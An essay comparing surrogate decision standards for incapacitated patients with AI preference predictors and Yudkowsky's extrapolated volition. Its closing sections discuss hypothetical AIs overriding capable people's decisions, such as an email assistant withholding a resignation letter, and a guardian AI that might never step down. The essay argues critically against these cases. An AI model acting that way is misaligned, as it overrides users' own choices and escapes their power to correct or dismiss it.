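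People may have thought the request no longer applied. The vignettes did not give the patient's chance of survival, how severe her dementia was, or what her life had been like before hospital. Someone who pictured her in constant distress might reasonably doubt that she had foreseen it. The researchers suggest that some people were trying to spare the patient and her family pain, and that others may have wrongly believed that nobody with dementia can have a good life. Margo's case contradicts that belief, but most people don't know about it.

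An earlier survey by some of the same researchers filled in part of what was missing. Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, gave each participant three vignettes, and stated what treatment would achieve in each:

- a physically healthy patient with dementia would return to her previous state;
- a patient with dementia who could not leave her bed would live longer in that state;
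- a patient with a clear mind who could not leave her bed would also live longer in that state.

The researchers also told participants that anyone with a directive had been fully healthy and clear-headed when completing it. Participants were still much less likely to recommend life-extending treatment for patients with dementia, and more likely to ignore a request for it. For patients with clear minds, they more often chose treatment that the patient had refused. When patients had thought about a directive but were unsure what they wanted, participants tended to choose what they would want for themselves.

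That last result looks like projection. A wife who projects has grounds for thinking that her husband resembles her, but these participants knew nothing about the patient beyond a few lines of text. In the 2026 survey too, people who would want life-sustaining treatment themselves were more likely to recommend it for others.

Free-text answers in the earlier survey suggested that personal experience of dementia made people more willing to overrule a patient's request for treatment. These people may have learned something about the disease that the patient did not know when she wrote her directive, or they may have been generalizing from one terrible death. We can't tell which from the answers, and the same doubt applies to any relative who says, "If she had seen what I saw, she would have changed her mind."

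People in both surveys gave advice about strangers, so a real spouse might do better, or might do worse under pressure. Hospital and insurance records cover real decisions, but they rarely show what the patient wanted. *The economics of decision-making in dementia care and related life-limiting illness* reports that Nicholas's team analyzed American data and found that patients with dementia had fewer burdensome treatments, transfers and deaths in hospital when a surrogate was involved, whether or not the patient had a directive. Many patients would be glad of that, but some may have wanted the treatment.

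### Whether directives and conversations help

In a randomized trial, *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication* (2001), Peter Ditto and colleagues found that surrogates did not predict a patient's wishes significantly more accurately after reading her directive, whether or not they also discussed it with her. The trial involved 401 older outpatients and the surrogates they had chosen. Some surrogates made their predictions without help, while others first read a directive that the patient had just completed, which dealt either with specific treatments or with general values. Some of those who read a directive also discussed it with the patient. Some pairs came away feeling that the surrogate understood the patient better, despite the lack of significant improvement in accuracy.

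Shalowitz and colleagues reached the same conclusion about earlier discussions between patients and surrogates. But several studies in the review by Clayton and colleagues suggest otherwise. Daniel Sulmasy and colleagues studied 300 pairs and found that the odds that a surrogate was right were nearly twice as high if the patient had spoken to them in detail about end-of-life care. In Sara Moorman's larger study of 2,750 pairs, such discussions made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know, but no less likely to be wrong.

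Ditto's trial deserves more weight than the other two studies because Sulmasy and Moorman didn't assign families to have a conversation. Families who talk frankly about death may already know each other well. The trial doesn't show whether many conversations over several years would do more than one session with a researcher.

Angelo Volandes and colleagues showed some surrogates a video of a patient with advanced dementia and gave others only a spoken description. All of the surrogates who saw the video correctly predicted the wishes of the patient they represented, compared with a third of the others. There were only 14 pairs of patients and surrogates, so a few different answers would have changed the result a great deal. The video may also have been distressing enough to lead nearly everyone to choose comfort care, in which case surrogates would have been right without knowing anything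 more about their patients.

Planning has purposes besides helping surrogates predict what patients would want. It may get patients the care they asked for or spare their families some distress. Nicholas and colleagues report that a 2021 review of research on advance care planning, by Ryan McMahan and colleagues, found that outcomes varied from study to study. An earlier study by Nicholas's team found that the link between directives and less aggressive treatment depended on where in the United States the patient lived. That makes sense if directives mainly matter when they differ from what the local hospital would have done anyway.

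Many directives also give few instructions about treatment. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* (Khaleghparast, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of heart failure patients in Minnesota, 41 percent of whom had a directive when the study began. About 90 percent of these documents named a surrogate, but fewer than half gave instructions about treatments such as resuscitation or a ventilator. Without those instructions, the surrogate has to guess what the patient would want, which the directive was supposed to make unnecessary.

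Hospitals can record patients' wishes incorrectly even when patients have stated them clearly. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study at several hospitals in which patients' stated wishes matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2 percent of the time. More accurate predictions by a surrogate would not help a patient whose doctors had written down the wrong instruction.

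### Preferences that change

A directive can also record a wish that the patient no longer has. Researchers test for this by asking people about the same treatments months or years apart. Catherine Auriemma and colleagues reviewed the results in 2014. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, summarize some of the research as showing that only 70 percent of patients' preferences for end-of-life care are stable over time.

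Surrogates predict patients' preferences correctly about 68 percent of the time. If nearly a third of preferences change, a patient's earlier answers predict her later ones about as well as a surrogate does. The comparison is rough because the studies used different patients, questions and intervals, but it suggests that some of surrogates' apparent ignorance may be due to patients changing their minds. If Irene's son correctly remembers what she told him two years ago, and she has since changed her mind, a vignette study counts him as wrong.

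Khaleghparast and colleagues describe Canadian hospital records of 250 people who died with heart failure. Many began with orders for every possible treatment and later moved to comfort care. A patient who had lost capacity by then could not have revised her directive to reflect the change.

People may be especially likely to change their minds about disability, because they are bad at predicting how it will feel. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* also cites a study of seriously ill patients, most of whom rated incontinence, living on a breathing or feeding tube, or needing care from others as bad as death or worse. Yet many people who live with serious disabilities say their lives are good. In 2005, Jason Riis and colleagues gave dialysis patients and healthy people handheld computers to record their moods repeatedly over a week. They found no evidence that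 the patients were less happy, although healthy people expected dialysis to make them much less happy.

This supports Dresser's doubt that Margo could know what she was refusing, at least if she refused because she expected to be miserable. But the dialysis patients could understand why they needed the machine, while Ray is terrified each time because he can't understand why he needs the needles.

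### How much leeway patients want to give

Accuracy matters most if patients want others to follow their preferences exactly. Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients whether they did in *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?* (1992). Each patient said whether they would want dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and then how much leeway their doctor and surrogate should have to override that choice if overriding it would be best for the patient. Thirty-nine percent would allow no leeway, 19 percent a little, 11 percent a lot, and 31 percent complete leeway.

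In 2000 Christina Puchalski and colleagues reported how seriously ill and elderly hospital patients answered a similar question. More than 70 percent would rather have their family and doctor decide about resuscitation than have their own stated preference followed.

Newer surveys also find many people willing to let others make decisions for them. *Older patients and intensive care* found that 73.1 percent of older patients would prefer someone else to take responsibility for decisions about life-sustaining treatment, and they named doctors and relatives equally often. More than a third had never thought about such treatment. Khaleghparast and colleagues pooled four studies of heart failure patients and estimated that 54 percent wanted a surrogate to decide, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 17 to 90 percent. One study found only 2 percent, and without it the estimate rose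 to 71 percent.

These questions differ slightly, because someone who has no opinion about ventilators and would leave the decision to her daughter has no preference for her daughter to overrule. Sehgal's patients had just stated a preference, so their answers are better evidence that people will let others depart from what they want.

For patients who grant leeway, the usual measure of accuracy is only partly relevant. If Irene has told her son that he may ignore her refusal of antibiotics if she turns out to be happy, he can choose differently from her and still do what she asked. The same decision would go against the wishes of a patient among the 39 percent who grant no leeway. Her son can't work out which group she is in from the fact that many people are flexible, so Irene has to tell him.

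If she gives him leeway, she is trusting his view of what a life like hers will be worth, and Nicholas's surveys suggest that many people have a very negative view of life with dementia. It would also help to tell him about the custard and the radio, or whatever she thinks might still make her days worth living.

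## Predicting a patient's choice with statistics and AI

If Irene tells her son about the custard and the radio, he can use that to judge what she would choose. Many people never tell their families such things, and some have nobody to tell. Even surrogates who know a patient well predict her stated wishes correctly only about 68 percent of the time. Some bioethicists therefore want to give families and doctors a patient preference predictor, a program that estimates from data what an incapacitated patient would have chosen.

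### From surveys to a patient's own emails

Annette Rid and David Wendler worked out the best-known version in 2014. Researchers would ask many people which treatments they would want in various imaginary illnesses, and record facts about them such as age, gender, religion and income. A program would then look for correlations between the facts and the answers. If Irene arrived at a hospital unconscious, staff would enter the same facts about her, and the program would estimate how likely she was to want a ventilator. Shalowitz and colleagues had earlier tested a cruder rule based only on a patient's prognosis.

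Other writers have suggested adding medical records and social media to the data a predictor uses. Refolo and colleagues mention evidence that a program can judge someone's personality from Facebook "likes" better than her spouse can, though judging her personality is very different from predicting her views on ventilators. They also report a survey of 1,169 people by Wendler's team, in which 78.9 percent said they would want a predictor to play a part in the decision if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2 percent said they would not.

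Critics complained that this kind of predictor treats a patient according to what similar people want. In response, Brian Earp and others proposed a personalized predictor, the P4, in 2024. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, now including Rid and Wendler, defend the P4 against every published criticism they could find.

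The P4 would start from a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Developers would then fine-tune the model, or train it further, on a much smaller collection, such as Irene's emails, medical records, questionnaires and interviews, so that it gives a higher probability to what Irene wrote. A doctor could then describe her pneumonia to the model and ask what she would want. If the developers train it too little on her own words, its answer may be the most common opinion in the text it first learned from.

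Ideally, Irene would have agreed to all this while she still had capacity. If she had not, Earp and colleagues would either let a surrogate consent to the use of her private messages or limit the model to what she had published. The model could run on a hospital's own computers, so her emails would not have to be sent elsewhere.

Nobody has finished and formally tested a P4. Ahmad (2025) reported in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* that no hospital was yet using an AI system of this general kind to make or recommend decisions for incapacitated patients.

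### The Swiss test

A Swiss and German team built the first predictor that used machine learning. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a large European survey of older people. They tried to predict one answer, whether the person would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped.

They trained three models. A simple model used only demographic facts, a clinical model used information that a hospital would probably have in its records, and a personalized model added richer information about the person's preferences. The data came from a survey, so the personalized model is not a P4. To avoid testing a model on people it was trained on, the researchers split the participants into five groups, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group.

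The highest average accuracy was 70.6 percent. All three models, including the one that used only demographic facts, did better than the participants' own partners.

Whether 70.6 percent accuracy is good depends on how many participants wanted CPR, because a program that always predicted "yes" would be right about everyone who did. Two other studies used the same national survey. *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* found that 58.6 percent of 1,430 people wanted CPR, and *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* put the share at 65.2 percent of 1,469 people, after weighting the answers to represent the population. The samples differ a little from Starke's, so the comparison is rough, but always predicting "yes" would probably have been right about 59 to 65 percent of the time. The machine learning therefore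 added about 5 to 12 percentage points.

The wording of the question also limits what the models could learn. The survey did not specify an illness, and nearly 85 percent of respondents were in good health or better, so many may have imagined collapsing tomorrow with years of life ahead. When researchers specify terminal cancer or advanced dementia, most people refuse CPR. If a hospital used the Swiss models for Irene once she had severe dementia, it could easily conclude that she wanted CPR when she did not.

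Most participants were also badly misinformed about CPR. Only 9.3 percent knew that a 70-year-old who receives it outside a hospital is very unlikely to survive to hospital discharge. Those who knew were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse it, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in health and social background. Under substituted judgment, a surrogate is supposed to imagine what the patient would choose if she had the facts a doctor would give her. A model trained on uninformed answers will reproduce the patients' mistake, and will do so more faithfully as it becomes more accurate. Researchers could correct much of this by explaining the odds before they ask the question, which would take less work than building a better model.

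### Two kinds of mistake

An accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes a predictor makes. Suppose 60 of 100 patients would want CPR and 40 would not. The table compares three predictors. In its last column, wrongly withholding CPR counts as three times as bad as wrongly giving it.

| Predictor | Correct | Wanted CPR, but predicted to refuse | Would refuse CPR, but predicted to want it | Harm |
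|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Cautious model | 70 | 2 | 28 | 34 |
| Bold model | 70 | 22 | 8 | 74 |

The cautious and bold models are equally accurate, but if doctors followed the bold one, 20 more people would go without CPR they wanted. Following it would also do far more harm than always assuming that the patient wants CPR. If giving unwanted CPR were as bad as withholding wanted CPR, both models would do better than that assumption by the same margin.

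Like Rehnquist in Nancy Cruzan's case, Ahmad thinks that wrongly withholding treatment is the worse mistake because it is irreversible, and he suggests penalizing it more heavily when training the model. But a woman who dreads surviving with brain damage more than dying would want a ratio other than three to one, and a developer who sets one ratio for everybody makes part of her decision for her.

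The kinds of errors can also differ between groups. A predictor might be 70 percent accurate for both white and Black patients but make the cautious model's mistakes about one group and the bold model's about the other. Ahmad reports that in the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have an order not to resuscitate, partly because of long-standing mistrust and partly because of different views about dying. A developer could force the program to predict refusal equally often for every group, but it would then attribute refusals to people who never wanted to refuse. If the developer leaves the difference alone, the program may reproduce the results of bad communication between doctors and patients. Ahmad recommends that auditors find out where a difference comes from before anyone corrects it. This is the right order, but records of past treatment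 will often not show whether a patient wanted CPR or had never had the alternative explained to them.

### Tests with language models

Language models have so far reached about the same accuracy as the Swiss models. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 samples of people's choices between treatments and had it predict other choices. It was right about 70 percent of the time. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53 percent with five sample questions to 64 percent with ten, and further questions added little.

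*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a later conference abstract by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, notes that such results came from data in which people's preferences were very similar. If most people want the same thing, a model can score well by learning what the average person wants. According to the abstract, it is still unclear whether language models can predict the choices of people whose preferences differ.

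*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that language models can predict an individual's choices. People decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, and researchers showed language models 20 of a person's decisions before asking them to predict others. The examples hardly helped. Yet a small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples predicted the person's other decisions correctly 82 percent of the time, so the examples contained enough information about the person, but the language models did not use it. However, fine-tuning might work better than putting examples in a prompt, and choosing who gets a kidney is not much like choosing one's own treatment.

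Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, another of Earp's co-authors, is working on a method that fits this result well, in which patients choose between options in concrete scenarios. Earp and colleagues put more weight on a study by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each. The researchers built simulations of the participants from the interviews and tested the simulations on questions from a social survey. Earp and colleagues write that "something like 85% accuracy" in medicine would be much better than most surrogates manage. But as they also explain, the 85 percent is relative to how consistently the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80 percent of their answers, for example, a simulation that did 85 percent as well would be right 68 percent of the time, which is what surrogates already achieve.

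It is fair to judge a program's accuracy against how consistently people answer the same question, because no program can predict an answer that someone would change a week later. But the same standard should apply to surrogates, and it removes much of the program's apparent lead over them.

### Whether a prediction can stand in for a choice

In 2024 the bioethicist Marco Annoni argued that no predictor, however accurate, can respect a patient's autonomy, because autonomy involves more than getting what one prefers. If a program correctly predicts that Irene would refuse antibiotics, she still has not refused them. Funer and Hempeler make a similar point when they treat an advance directive as an authorization, as does Brudney when he says that an incapacitated patient's will plays no part in the decision.

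Earp and colleagues reply that a predictor helps others respect the autonomy the patient used to have, by tying her treatment to the values she held then. They also propose that it only inform the people who decide. Annoni's objection applies just as much to a guess by Irene's son, so it is no reason to prefer his guess to the program's. However, if Irene appointed her son, he has her authorization to decide, which the program lacks.

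She could also authorize the program. Earp and colleagues would use it by default for anyone known to have wanted it. But most people would presumably never say whether they wanted it, just as most never write a directive. Although four-fifths of the people in Wendler's survey approved of using a predictor, their approval does not authorize anyone to use one on a patient who would have disapproved.

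Annoni's objection largely disappears if people use the program while they still have capacity. Two groups of commentators have suggested letting it draft an advance directive, which the person would then correct and sign. The result would be her own decision, provided that she thought the draft through and did not just accept it. This would also partly answer the philosopher Heidi Mertes, who asks why anyone should use a P4 when a directive is simpler. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write a directive.

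*AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes also using predictions in decisions about a patient's best interests, which seems a more natural place for them. A judge applying the English act already has to consider what James or Irene would have wanted, alongside pain, prospects and the family's views. The judge can weigh an uncertain prediction with these other considerations without treating it as the patient's own decision.

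### Whose reasons the program uses

Two people of the same age, sex and religion may want opposite treatments, or the same treatment for different reasons. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped build the Swiss models, argued that respecting a patient's autonomy means understanding and applying her personal reasons, which requires a shared history with her. On their view, predicting her choice correctly without relying on her reasons does not respect her autonomy.

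Earp and colleagues doubt that this matters so much. It helps to know that Grandpa would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25 percent chance of full recovery, even if nobody knows why. They add that a P4's output could include reasons for people to check, for example that in June 1990 John wrote to a friend about his father's stroke and said he would never want to be kept alive like that.

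Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, uses this kind of example to argue against them. If John's email exists, his family would do better to read it. Fine-tuning blends it with everything else he wrote and loses the date, the recipient and any sign that he was joking. If he never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce an answer, based on patterns among people in general. If people who order Chinese takeout and watch horror films tend to refuse life support, the model might predict, because John did both, that he would refuse it too. Critics objected to the same kind of reasoning in the population predictor. Here it is harder to notice, because the answer may be in John's style.

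Marchegiani instead proposes a Patient Preference Retriever, which would search a patient's messages and records for passages relevant to the decision. It would show them word for word, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against treatment. The family and doctors would then interpret them.

The dilemma is persuasive about John's email but leaves out many cases in between. A patient may have written hundreds of things about independence, risk and her grandchildren, none of which settles whether she would want a ventilator, though together they make one answer more likely. A retriever would give her daughter 40 conflicting passages, which the daughter might weigh according to what she would want for herself. A P4 could in principle weigh them better, but nobody has shown that it does, and the kidney study suggests that language models can miss what is distinctive about a person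 even when given the relevant evidence. Until someone shows that a P4 does better, a family is safer relying on the passages.

The passages can also be misleading, since people present an edited version of themselves online. Earp and colleagues point out that patients may do the same when a doctor asks about their values in front of their family.

### When the family and the program disagree

Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues worry that families will find it hard to resist a program that gives a direct, numerical answer to an agonizing question. Vasiliki Rahimzadeh expects that a surrogate who disagrees with the program will feel she has to prove it wrong.

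Earp and colleagues would make the program optional and keep people responsible for the decision. They think disagreeing with its prediction could be useful, because a son who has to explain why he rejects it may notice that he is thinking about money or his own fear of losing his mother. They also hope the program would ease the strain on surrogates, who might no longer feel that the decision rested on them alone.

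That last hope is hard to reconcile with the others. The program comforts Irene's son to the extent that he relies on it for the decision, and the critics worry that he will rely on it too much. It can expose his motives only if he has to explain why he ignored it, but if the doctors expect that explanation, the program is not really optional.

How much he should defer to the program depends on how accurate each of them is. Suppose he and the program are each right 70 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in 49 percent of cases and both are wrong in 9 percent, so when they agree, they are right about 84 percent of the time (49 out of 58). When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the prediction gives him no reason to change his mind. In practice, both will tend to be wrong about patients with unusual wishes, so they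 will be right less than 84 percent of the time when they agree.

Nikola Biller-Andorno and colleagues argue that a P4 should clearly outperform surrogates before anyone uses it to question their judgment or settle their disputes. The numbers support this position, since a predictor with about 70 percent accuracy can reassure a family but isn't reliable enough to overrule it.

The case for a predictor is stronger for patients who have no surrogate, because otherwise a doctor who knows nothing about them would decide. But such a patient also has nobody to consent to the use of her private messages. Unless she agreed in advance, the program would have to rely on what she had made public or on facts about people like her.

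### An answer that nobody can check

Nobody can check a prediction against what an incapacitated patient would have chosen, and even if the patient recovers, illness may have changed their preferences. Earp and colleagues accept this but reply that the same is true of surrogates' guesses. They suggest testing a predictor with hypothetical cases, as researchers test surrogates. They also suggest studying people close to losing capacity, and comparing a prediction made from earlier data with what these people say just before they lose capacity and, if possible, after they regain it.

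The reply is fair as a comparison, and the second kind of study would improve on imaginary cases. But undetectable mistakes are more worrying in a program that many hospitals share. When Irene's son misjudges her, he harms one patient, and another family will make a different mistake. A program with a hidden tendency to predict refusal would repeat the same mistake wherever hospitals used it, and the patients who could have complained would have died without treatment.

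It is also somewhat unclear what would count as a correct prediction. The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether a P4 should predict what the patient would choose or what best fits her values. Earp and colleagues prefer the second, and would set aside choices that come from a morbid fear of needles, weakness of will or passing emotions.

This follows the endorsed life account that Wendler developed with Phillips, but the tests do not measure it. The Swiss study scored its models against what people said they would choose. If a program worked as Earp and colleagues want, and based its prediction on what a participant valued rather than on her fear, the researchers would have marked it wrong whenever fear led her to choose something else. A figure such as 70.6 percent is therefore evidence that a program can predict choices, including mistaken ones, but little evidence about whether it can identify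 the values behind them.

Phillips and Wendler limited this kind of correction by relying on attitudes the patient actually had, such as her regret about the fear. A P4 would have to find such attitudes in what the patient wrote. Ray left plenty of messages about never giving up, but none about whether he was proud of this or sometimes thought it foolish. A program that treated his refusal to give up as a lapse would be correcting him without evidence that he wanted to be corrected.

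The developers would also have to decide where to end Ray's record. Ahmad warns against a "frozen self", a model that presents old values as current ones, and wants systems to be updated as patients change. Earp and colleagues want to use the values a patient held when last autonomous, but Ray lost capacity to dementia over several years. If the training data stop at his diagnosis, the program will probably predict that he would continue dialysis. If they include the next two years, when he wrote mostly about being tired and wanting to be left in peace, it may predict that he would stop.

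## Extrapolated volition compared with the surrogate standards

A patient preference predictor estimates what one patient would have decided about one treatment. By contrast, Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that an AI powerful enough to shape humanity's future should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He wrongly guesses that it is in box A, so he asks for that box. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B but gives him box A has done what Fred said without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would decide under better conditions, such as if Fred knew where the diamond was.

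Someone who knows Fred's volition must still decide how to help him. Yudkowsky lists several ways, including advising Fred to ask for box B, opening both boxes so he can look, handing him box B, and secretly moving the diamond into box A. Only the first two leave the choice to Fred. A surrogate for an unconscious patient rarely faces this decision because the patient cannot take advice, but an AI serving people who can would face it constantly.

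The full proposal changes much more than one fact. The AI would imagine that people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because, he says, Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, although he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes one day to hate nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

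Yudkowsky calls the gap between a person's present outlook and the extrapolated one "distance". At a short distance, the person would agree with the extrapolated answer as soon as someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would need a long education first, and at a long distance they could not understand the answer. If the extrapolation became too unpredictable or contradictory, Yudkowsky thinks the AI should stop guessing and call a programmer or shut down.

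The AI would act where many people's extrapolated volitions agree, taking account of how strong and clear each one is. It could also replace itself with another arrangement that people would prefer. In a later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky reserves the idea for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident that they can align it.

A surrogate decides for one patient, so the closest comparison is an AI that extrapolates one person's volition. A commenter on *Alignment do what I would have wanted you to do* calls the instruction in its title a single-person version of Yudkowsky's proposal.

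### Advice from a stranger

Philosophers had already tried to define what is good for a person by what she would want if fully informed. Peter Railton, who defended such a full-information theory in 1986, gave the example of Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. Railton asks what the informed version would want for the actual person because the two may need different things. An Irene who had mastered all of mathematics might want a library of proofs for herself but still see that the actual Irene would rather have a radio.

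Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that the informed version of a person may have changed so much that the actual person has no reason to defer to her. Yudkowsky raises a similar worry about Fred, whose people have never heard of AI. Fred would need years of education before he could say how to program one, and by then he would have rejected much of what his people believe. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognize the educated Fred.

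A stranger such as a surgeon can advise us on how to get well without claiming to know better than we do whether we want to. But the educated Fred is supposed to say what Fred himself wants, so he needs some connection to Fred that a clever stranger lacks. One possible connection is that Fred would accept each change that turned him into the educated Fred.

Yudkowsky includes a similar condition: the AI would count only those desires that Fred would want it to count. Phillips and Wendler treat the patient who regretted her fear of needles in a similar way, though Yudkowsky does not draw the parallel. Phillips and Wendler rely on a regret she actually had, whereas the AI could also leave out a desire that Fred would disown only after he had improved in other ways. The more such steps the AI takes, the less its answer depends on Fred's actual attitudes.

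Someone also has to choose where the process starts. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* asks what would make a starting point acceptable, how the model of a person's values should then develop, and on what basis anyone could decide. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people have preferences at several levels, from momentary to long-term, and that it is unclear which should have authority. Ray's surrogate had the same problem choosing among only three versions of him.

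Yudkowsky concedes that the programmers' starting point could have a huge effect. He hopes the process would correct their mistakes by rewriting itself, but accepts that different starting points might lead to different results, each the best by its own standard. If so, a process could meet its own standard without having found what Fred wants.

### The standards side by side

Yudkowsky compares his AI with friends, parents and genies. The comparison with surrogates in this table is not his. Its definition of substituted judgment comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and its version of best interests is the English one.

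| | Substituted judgment | Best interests | Extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The patient lacks capacity for this decision | The patient lacks capacity for this decision | No finding about the person, since the AI covers everyone from the start |
| What the decider changes | Restores capacity and supplies the medical facts, but leaves values alone | Nothing, but weighs the patient's point of view with the rest of her welfare | Improves knowledge, thinking and character |
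| What counts as evidence | What she said, did and valued | The same, plus her prospects and present feelings | A model of her mind, perhaps based on a complete reading of her brain |
| Who can object | Relatives, doctors and, in some ways, the patient | The same people | Anyone, but the AI may conclude that they would withdraw the objection on reflection |
| Who reviews the decision | A court | A court | Programmers beforehand, perhaps a "Last Judge", and then the extrapolated volitions themselves |

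The Last Judge would be a tolerant, broad-minded person who looked at the predicted outcome and answered yes or no before the AI acted. Yudkowsky was unsure whether the design would need one. He expected even a good future to contain things that would horrify people now, as America in 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. He asked whether people in the past should have a veto over the future.

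The dispute about Margo also concerned two selves at different times, but the earlier Margo had existed and signed a directive. The improved self in Yudkowsky's proposal is imaginary and may never exist. Dworkin sided with the earlier Margo because she could still judge what mattered in her life, and Dresser sided with the later one because people could still affect her interests. An ordinary adult today can make such judgments and has interests that others can affect, so both reasons favor her over an imaginary successor.

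Extrapolation also has trouble with some of the patients for whom the surrogate standards exist, such as infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease. Yudkowsky writes that if the AI extrapolated only their own volitions, it might find that they lacked the complexity to want what most of us would call rescue. An infant might develop into some strange "super-infant" instead of growing up. He would rather let the extrapolated majority decide what happens to them, though he admits that the right answer isn't obvious. Liacos faced the same problem with Joseph Saikewicz, and in both cases the decision rests mostly on other people's idea of what is good for the person.

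### The argument from precedent

Courts and families act on choices that patients never made. Someone might argue that this supports letting an AI do the same for everyone. No single writer puts the argument in quite this form, but it needs something like these premises:

1. When a patient cannot decide, a surrogate may act on what she would have chosen.
2. So a choice that someone would make under better conditions can justify acting for them, even though they never made it.
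3. The people whom a very capable AI would serve are in the same position as the patient.
4. The AI could work out what they would choose at least as well as a surrogate can.

If all four are true, the AI may act on people's idealized preferences.

The first premise has wide support, but American courts apply it unevenly. Johnson and Cerminara (2025) write that American law puts autonomy before best interests, yet courts using either standard often forbid surrogates to withdraw life-sustaining treatment from conscious patients. Rose Wendland lost such a case. Courts therefore seem especially wary of relying on an imagined choice when the patient is conscious, as nearly everyone an AI served would be.

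The second premise goes beyond the law, which lets a surrogate imagine the patient with her capacity restored but not wiser than she ever was. The fourth premise depends on future technology, and the AI's answers would be as hard to check as those of today's preference predictors.

The third premise is the weakest, as the man who wants to resign tonight after a quarrel with his boss shows. Suppose his email assistant withholds his letter because it correctly predicts that he will be glad next week if he stays. He understood what resigning would mean, weighed it badly and made his decision clear. The law lets him make unwise choices, so no surrogate could have stopped the letter on his behalf.

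A defender could answer that capacity comes in degrees and that the law draws a somewhat arbitrary line. The man's anger may distort his thinking more than mild dementia distorts Irene's. That is true, but it overlooks why surrogates need hypothetical choices in the first place. Somebody has to decide for an unconscious woman, and if her family doesn't ask what she would have chosen, her doctors will probably follow their own opinions. Nobody has to decide for the man. The prediction about him would replace his own decision, while the prediction about her replaces someone else's. (Philosophers have long debated paternalism and hypothetical consent in general, but this difference matters on most views.)

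Yudkowsky accepts much of this when people deal with one another. He thinks we shouldn't extrapolate a friend's volition beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it." His reasons are that people extrapolate badly and like to meddle in others' lives for their own good. An AI might have neither fault, and he writes that "different precautions apply."

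The risk of doctors making mistakes is only one reason for the rule that they must accept a capable patient's refusal. Most people would still object if a doctor who never made mistakes operated on the patient by force, so a better predictor would not remove every reason for the rule.

Yudkowsky's other example is a genie that warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, then grants it when Fred insists. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between killing by genie and killing by bullet. He is right that a decent genie would refuse, but a doctor can refuse to prescribe poison without claiming to know what the patient would want on reflection. Refusing does not entitle the doctor to give the patient another treatment that she has turned down. The example supports an AI that declines some requests, but an AI that overrides people's decisions about their own lives needs a different argument.

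The third premise holds for some decisions. Suppose the woman with the shellfish allergy asks an assistant to order her dinner, then boards a flight and can't be reached. The soup she usually likes now contains shrimp, so the assistant picks another. The assistant's choice is very close to substituted judgment, and it gives no reason to stop consulting her after she lands.

Some future decisions might also be too complicated for anyone to understand. Under the English test, a healthy adult would keep her legal right to make them, because a person lacks capacity only if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to decide. If Parliament dropped that requirement, everyone might lack capacity for a decision that only a superhuman AI could follow. But capacity has never required expert knowledge. A patient can agree to heart surgery without understanding how her heart works, provided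 she understands how the operation may help or harm her. If an AI could explain how its options may help or harm us, it would have little justification for deciding without us.

### The child in the sandpit

A far more capable AI might be unable to explain its decisions to people. Their relationship to it might then be like that of children to adults, who routinely make decisions for them. Yudkowsky names parents and children as an exception to his rule about friends, though he calls such exceptions dangerous.

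Some people discussing AI alignment have compared the AI to a parent who builds a sandpit. The parent removes a shard of glass but lets the child arrange the sand, rather than working out what arrangement the child would ideally want and creating it. The child plays, learns and eventually no longer needs the parent. Similarly, the AI would keep people safe while they became wiser and decided for themselves what they wanted. Nobody would have to trust a simulation of wiser people, because the actual people could notice problems and change course.

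Critics reply that we know children grow up because we have seen it happen, but we have no comparable evidence that adults will become wise enough for the AI to leave them alone. Defenders answer that some people do become much wiser, and that the people in the sandpit could later decide whether they still needed the AI. That answer depends on their having the power to dismiss the AI, since a guardian who alone judges whether his ward is ready may never step down.

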